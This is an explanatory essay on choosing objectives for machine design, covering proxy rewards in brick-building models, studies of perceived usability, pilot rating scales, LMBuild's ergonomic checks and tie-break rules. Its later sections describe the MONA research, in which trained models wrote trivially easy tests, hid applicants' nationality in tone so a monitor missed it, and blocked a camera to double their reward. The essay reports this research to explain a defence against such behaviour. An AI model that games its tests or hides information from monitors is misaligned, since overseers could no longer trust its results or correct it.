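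When Xu and colleagues removed the rewards for bridging and connection, the overlap with the requested shape rose from 0.907 to 0.978. But the model filled the shape with many small, loose bricks, and the connected share of the structure fell from 97 to 46 per cent. The rewards therefore made the structure much sounder, with a small loss in accuracy of shape. Even with all the terms in place, only 49 per cent of the structures were fully connected. Small loose pieces probably remained because each one lowers the weighted sum by only a small fraction of 2 points, whereas a minimum requirement would have ruled them out.

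### Scoring well by barely moving

A measure of stability is a proxy too, and a machine can score well on it without being useful. Suppose that a designer measures a catapult's stability by how little its frame rocks during a throw:

stability = 1 − (largest tilt / tipping angle).

A catapult that throws 70 metres and rocks by 18.6 degrees, when it would tip over at 26.6, has a stability of 0.30. One that barely swings its arm throws 5 metres, hardly rocks and has a stability of almost 1. If the score is distance/100 plus stability, the good catapult gets 1.00 and the feeble one gets 1.05. An automatic search would move towards the feeble one, because throwing harder makes the frame rock more.

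Brick-building models show a similar failure. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Post-Training for LEGO Spatial-Physics Reasoning*, trained a model with a reward of

(1 − λ) × validity + λ × shape match,

where validity is the share of bricks that are of an allowed type, lie within bounds and don't collide. It is a weaker requirement than stability, but a structure has to meet it before it can stand. The table gives the results for three values of λ. A vision model rated how well each structure matched its description, and the last column compares its shape with that of a reference structure.

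| Reward | Validity | Match with the description | Match with the reference shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity only (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Both equally (λ = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Shape only (λ = 1) | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

When validity was the only reward, the model learned to place its bricks perfectly but often did not build the requested object. Yuan and colleagues call this PhysHack and trace it partly to the training examples, which included valid structures that lacked essential parts, such as jars without a body. The vision model's scores are not independent evidence, because the researchers had also used it to select training examples, but the three rewards ranked in the same order on a separate measure of visual similarity. Surprisingly, rewarding shape alone gave the worst match in shape. The validity term apparently also helped the model learn to build at all.

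A system can also have a high pass rate while doing little of what it was asked to do. *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested BrickGPT on 512 descriptions of models that people had built. Its structures were valid 99 per cent of the time, but their average match with the descriptions was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra, using the paper's building and checking tools, scored 0.77, and all of its structures were valid. BrickGPT was at a disadvantage, since it had learned only 21 categories of object and eight types of brick. Still, the two systems would have seemed nearly equal on validity alone. The check in *BrickWright* looks for collisions and floating parts but does not calculate forces, so it would pass a structure with a long, heavy arm hanging from a single stud.

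The catapult's designer could avoid the problem by measuring stability only while the machine does its job. Averaging the distance over disturbed runs does this automatically, since a 5-metre throw adds only 5 metres no matter how still the frame stays. Multiplying the two quantities instead of adding them also works in this example, giving 0.21 for the good catapult and 0.05 for the feeble one. The designer can quickly test any such objective by scoring a machine that does nothing. Under the original sum, a block of wood lying on the ground scores 1.00, the same as the catapult that throws 70 metres.

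## Including perceived functionality in the objective

A designer can also score a machine on its perceived functionality, which is how well people believe it works or will work. People's ratings may be evidence that the machine works, and a good opinion may be valuable in itself, because someone has to choose, operate, repair and trust the machine.

As evidence, ratings matter less as tests improve. Suppose that performance varies among designs with a standard deviation of 1, that ratings correlate 0.5 with performance, and that a test measures performance with a random error of standard deviation s. If everything is normal and the raters' errors are independent of the test's, the best estimate of performance combines the two. With ratings converted to the same scale as performance, the weight on the rating, relative to the weight on the test, is

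s² / 3.

If the test's error is as large as the differences among designs, the rating should get a third as much weight as the test. If the error is a tenth as large as those differences, the rating should get one three-hundredth as much. A rating should get more weight if it reflects something the test leaves out. For example, a person who distrusted RoboBuilder's more complicated robots would have had useful information even after the simulation.

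Even with better tests, perceived functionality matters because it affects whether people use a machine. If a pump can deliver 100 litres a minute but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owners will think it is broken and not use it, its expected output is 50 litres a minute. A pump that delivers 90 litres a minute and has a 90 per cent chance of use is better, with an expected output of 81. However, a saw guard that looks solid but isn't may encourage people to put their hands near the blade, so a designer should test the guard before counting people's trust in it as a benefit.

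### Cash machines that look easy to use

Much of the research on perceived functionality concerns screens and household products, which are easier to vary than engines. Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, asked 26 people, most of them designers or engineers, to arrange the same keys and displays on a cash machine's screen. 252 students then rated how easy to use and how beautiful each layout looked, both on ten-point scales. The two average ratings correlated at 0.59 across the layouts.

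The researchers, who worked at Hitachi's design centre, also interviewed interface designers and collected seven rules for making a cash machine easy to use. One rule was that the cancel key should be far from the number keys, so that people don't press it by mistake. For six of the rules, the correlation between the relevant measurement of a layout and its apparent ease of use was between −0.31 and 0.14. With only 26 layouts, correlations that small are hard to distinguish from zero.

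The exception was the arrangement of the number keys, which had a coefficient of 0.73. But this kind of coefficient measures only the strength of an association, not whether people preferred what the designers recommended. Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, examined the Japanese ratings more closely and found that they favoured a horizontal row of keys, which the designers had advised against because it makes the hand move inefficiently.

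Nobody in the Japanese study used the layouts, and "inherent usability" meant agreement with the designers' rules. The study therefore shows that students and designers disagreed about what makes a cash machine easy to use, but not which group was right.

Among 104 Israeli engineering students, beauty and apparent ease had a correlation of 0.92. Tractinsky had expected a weaker link than in Japan because he thought Israeli culture was less concerned with aesthetics. Differences in beauty could account statistically for 85 per cent of the variation in apparent ease, compared with 35 per cent in Japan. One possible reason is that the layouts' average scores were more spread out in Israel, so the same amount of random error would lower the correlation less. The link remained strong when 81 other students rated beauty and ease in separate rounds, so asking both questions about a layout at the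 same time was not the main cause. It also remained strong when another 108 worked at their own computers.

*Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* (Thielsch, 2015) compared first impressions of websites with actual use. Fifty-seven students saw screenshots of ten websites for a twentieth of a second, half a second or ten seconds, and rated how usable they expected each site to be. They then did tasks on the sites and rated them again. The expected ratings had no significant relationship with task completion, the time taken or the ratings after use, but they correlated highly with ratings of the sites' looks.

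Ten websites are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Thielsch cites an earlier study of nine online bookshops, in which ratings made before use correlated at 0.21 to 0.28 with task time. He also cites a study in which usability ratings made after a twentieth of a second were highly stable, with a correlation of 0.92. First impressions can therefore be consistent but inaccurate, as the bracket raters' were.

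### Painted can openers

An attractive layout may really be easier to use, so a correlation between ratings of attractiveness and ease of use does not prove that beauty misleads anyone. Monk and Lelos (2007), in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product*, avoided this problem by varying only the appearance of can openers. They bought two of each of four models and made one of each pair more attractive, mostly by painting the handles red or a blotchy green. Each participant saw only the attractive set or only the ugly one, and rated from 1 to 5 how appealing the can openers looked and how easy they were to use.

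| Participants | Appeal, ugly set → attractive set | Ease of use, ugly set → attractive set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students | 1.90 → 3.45 | 2.53 → 3.13 |
| 32 people aged 60 or over | 2.44 → 2.98 | 2.87 → 2.98 (not significant) |
| Another 32 people aged 60 or over | Not asked | 2.80 → 3.08 |

The students rated ease of use after opening a tin, so the paint still influenced their ratings after they had tried the machine. The older people gave ratings before and after use, and the table averages the two sets. Paint had less effect on this group, perhaps because the researchers chose the colours with the help of students.

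Age also affected which model people rated highest. The students rated the cheapest, simplest model lowest and the most expensive one highest. The older people did the reverse, even though the makers had designed the expensive models for people with a weak grip. Monk and Lelos suspect that the older people preferred a tool they already knew. A designer who includes perceived functionality in an objective has to decide whose perception to count, because different age groups can rank the same four models in opposite orders.

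Not every experiment has found that looks affect perceived ease of use. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, gave each of 80 people one of four versions of an online shop, which combined good or poor looks with good or poor usability. Looks did not affect how usable people found the shop, but usability affected how attractive they found it afterwards. In *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance*, by contrast, 331 people's ratings of usability differed between an attractive and an unattractive website, although the researchers varied only the looks.

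Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. A simple comparison of two groups of 40 would miss a real effect of a third of a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. Using a badly designed shop may also have affected ratings more than its appearance did. Together, the studies are good evidence that looks influence ratings before use, but weaker evidence that the influence lasts.

If an attractive design helps people work better, that benefit should count as part of performance. *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance* reviews nine earlier studies. Four found that people performed better with a more attractive interface, two found that they performed worse, and three found no significant difference. A designer who thinks an attractive control panel will help can time people using it. Any benefit will appear in the test results, so a separate bonus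 for beauty would count it twice.

### What a pilot's rating records

Test pilots give ratings of a more careful kind. The Cooper–Harper scale, which George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published in 1969, runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The pilot flies a specified task, such as holding a given height during an approach, with limits agreed beforehand for "desired" and "adequate" performance. The pilot then works through up to three questions:

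- Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
- Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is between 7 and 9.
- Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6, and otherwise it is between 1 and 3.

Within each group of three numbers, the pilot chooses mainly by how hard they had to work to make up for the aircraft's faults. That effort is hard to measure from outside. Two aircraft may both stay within 30 metres of the intended height while one exhausts its pilot, and a record of height alone would not distinguish them. The pilot's opinion of the effort comes close to measuring directly what the designer wants, since part of the aim is an aircraft that people can fly without strain.

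Norton and Allen's flight tests showed that light controls could keep pilots from noticing instability. Pilots cannot report what they don't notice, so their handling ratings cannot replace measurements of stability.

The numbers on the scale are also ordered categories with unequal steps between them. An aircraft is satisfactory at both 2 and 3, but going from 6 to 7 means the pilot can no longer do the task adequately with a tolerable workload. If one pilot gives a 2 and another an 8, the average of 5 corresponds to a usable aircraft with moderate faults, which neither pilot described. It would be better to ask why they disagreed than to average their ratings.

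Pilots can't rate an aircraft until someone has built it or a simulator, so for early designs engineers have looked for measurable properties that predict pilots' opinions. One of these is stick force per g, the extra pull on the control stick needed for each additional g of acceleration. An aircraft's wings bear 1 g in level flight. If they can safely bear 7 g, then at 10 newtons per g a pull of 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram bag, takes them to the limit. A frightened pilot could do that by accident. At 100 newtons per g, the same manoeuvre needs 600 newtons, and the pilot may be unable to pull out of a dive.

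To set such a requirement, engineers measure the property on several aircraft, collect pilots' opinions of each, and find the range that pilots accept. This turns perceived functionality into a measured quantity with a lower and an upper limit. Designers can then calculate the value for a new aircraft before anyone flies it. Engineers still have to check the range against pilots' opinions when the aircraft or the job changes. For example, pilots wanted more stability when flights became longer.

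### Geometric stand-ins for a user

People cannot try every design when a search produces thousands of them. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry instead of human users. It tested 30 AI systems on designing 200 objects, including office chairs, toilets and excavators. The operability score depends on whether an object has the necessary parts, whether its joints move properly in a physics simulator, and on several checks of whether a person could physically use it.

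| Check | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Reach | A control lies within 0.70 metres of the user's estimated eye position |
| Clearance | At least 90 per cent of the space that the user's body needs is free |
| Grip | The two smallest dimensions of a part to be held are between 15 and 70 millimetres |
| Usable surface | The surface covers at least 0.05 square metres, at the expected height where one is known |

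Beyond 0.70 metres, the score for reach falls steadily with the distance d, in metres:

1 − (d − 0.70) / 1.4.

A standing user's eyes are assumed to be 1.40 metres above the ground. A foot pedal on the floor 0.30 metres in front of the user is about 1.43 metres from the eyes and scores only 0.48, although it is exactly where a pedal should be.

To avoid penalising designs for this kind of mismatch, Liu and colleagues switch off a check whenever the real reference object scores below 0.5 on it. For tasks with no such reference for human use, they switch off all the human checks except contact with the ground. This is reasonable, since a rule that fails a good commercial product is probably wrong for that product. But if the reference machine has a floor pedal and the reach check is off, a design with its pedal two metres behind the user would lose no points for reach.

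The checks also cover only the user's body. A machine could pass all of them and still have a row of identical levers that nobody can tell apart. LMBuild's developers describe the checks as standardised proxies, not ergonomic standards. A designer who wants to know whether people understand or trust a machine still has to ask them.

LMBuild scores appearance separately from operability. Two AI models judge each object's proportions, coherence and refinement from plain grey images, on a scale adjusted to match human ratings. Claude Opus 5 had the best operability score, 22.1 out of 100, and scored 69.3 for appearance. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2 for operability and 71.2 for appearance. The operability and appearance scores are not directly comparable, because the two scales measure different things and operability requires many conditions to hold together.

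Across the 19 general-purpose language models in the study, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.95, so someone who picks a model by how its objects look will tend to get one whose objects also work better. The correlation is this high partly because the models differ greatly in general ability. Of the four models with the highest appearance scores, all between 69 and 72, the one that scored lowest for appearance had the highest operability. The correlation is also little help in deciding which of a single model's designs to build, because it compares averages over many objects.

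Stating users' needs in advance helped more than repeated revision. Operability rose by an average of 12.0 points when the request specified an object's functions, such as that a fan's head must swing from side to side. Letting the models revise their work over three rounds, with error reports and images, improved scores by only about 2 per cent overall. Automatic designers may therefore benefit from written requirements, much as aircraft designers do.

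### A weighted sum or a tie-break

If people's opinions still matter after testing, the designer has to combine them with performance. Suppose three designs have the following results, with ratings from 1 to 10.

| Design | Performance | Rating | Performance + 10 × rating | Performance + 20 × rating | Within 5% of the top performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 2 | 120 | 140 | Yes |
| E | 97 | 6 | **157** | 217 | **Yes, and the better rated** |
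| F | 80 | 7 | 150 | **220** | No |

E is the best choice at a weight of 10, and F is the best choice at a weight of 20. They tie at a weight of 17, where F's one-point lead in rating exactly offsets its 17-point deficit in performance. As with stability, few people could say in advance which weight is right.

With the tie-break, the designer instead finds the best measured performance, keeps every design within 5 per cent of it, and builds the one that people rate highest. This picks E without the designer having to decide how much performance to give up for a higher rating.

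The tie-break also limits how much performance the designer can lose. As long as the test is sound, the loss can't exceed 5 per cent, because designs that perform worse than that are excluded before looks are considered. If the rating were instead added to performance with a weight of 10, a design that performs at 60 and has a perfect rating of 10 would score 160 and beat E, even though its performance is 40 per cent below the best.

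The tie-break also works with scales whose steps are unequal, like the pilots' scale, because it uses only the order of the ratings. And people need to rate only the designs that pass the performance cut, perhaps three out of a thousand.

The rule has some awkward properties. It excludes a design that performs at 94.9, however highly people rate it. Adding a design can also change which existing design wins. If design G performs at 103 and has a rating of 1, the cut rises to 97.85, E drops out, and D wins with its rating of 2. An exploit that scored 200 would eliminate every genuine design, so the designer should check that the top score is real before calculating the margin.

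The margin should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the test. If repeated tests of one design vary by 3 per cent, D's lead over E may be luck, and choosing the better-rated design may not sacrifice any performance. A designer who sets a wider margin is choosing to give up some performance for a better opinion of the design, and can say so.

Sometimes neither rule is necessary. If the designer can estimate how likely people are to use each machine, they can multiply its performance by that probability to get the expected benefit. With probabilities of 50, 90 and 95 per cent, the expected benefits of D, E and F would be 50, 87.3 and 76. If the ratings matter only as evidence, the designer should use them to estimate performance and give a machine no additional credit for them.

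### Rewarding merit that people can foresee

These rules all rely on measured performance to keep bad designs out. The strongest case for giving people's foresight a larger role comes from research on training AI agents, whose earlier actions can influence how later ones are measured. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called myopic (short-sighted) optimisation with non-myopic approval.

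In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step i that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where T is the last step and later rewards may count for somewhat less. A high reward at the end therefore reinforces whatever earlier actions helped to produce it, including any that made the final test easier to pass. MONA trains each action only on

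rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing how things turn out. An agent gains nothing from an early trick that pays off later unless the overseer thinks the trick is a good idea. Training on human approval of results is different, because there the agent can gain by making the result look good.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.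 Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement did not come from better supervision.

The next task involved invented loan applications. A model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing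 the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

In the third task, the closest to a machine, a simulated agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the session when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, for twice the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the job well, but for at least one planning distance it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

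These results show that the method can work, but the researchers built the tasks to contain this kind of exploit, and two of the tasks had only two steps. In another experiment, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a series of auctions. The agents tried colluding but settled into honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps.

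MONA's protection also disappears if approval depends on information about outcomes. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the job, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. A similar problem could arise if the overseer consulted a prediction market, in which people bet on results. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the rewritten application without knowing the reason for their prediction.

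Another objection is that MONA removes one incentive to cheat but does not guarantee honest behaviour. It doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. An agent can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model may pursue long-term aims it acquired in some other way, even if MONA doesn't reward them.

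MONA loses performance because an agent that learns only from steps people can see the point of will rarely discover strategies that surprise them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Experts might likewise have rejected the steps that led to NASA's crooked antenna. The researchers do prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, an agent trained perfectly with MONA earns at least as much as the expert. Because of the loss in performance, they advise against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025 and recommend better monitoring instead. They intend MONA for more capable systems, whose exploits people may be unable to detect.

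In machine design, MONA's usefulness depends on whether the designing agent can influence the test. If an agent submits a complete catapult and someone else measures the throw, the whole task is a single step, so MONA would offer no protection against a flaw in the simulator. Rewarding designs for how well engineers expect them to work would mainly penalise unfamiliar designs that work. MONA could help when the agent writes its own test first, as some of the agents in FunCADBench did. Engineers could then reward the test for how thoroughly they expect it to examine the machine, and reward the machine for its measured result. The agent would have no reason to write an easy test, and an odd-looking catapult could still score highest by throwing farthest.
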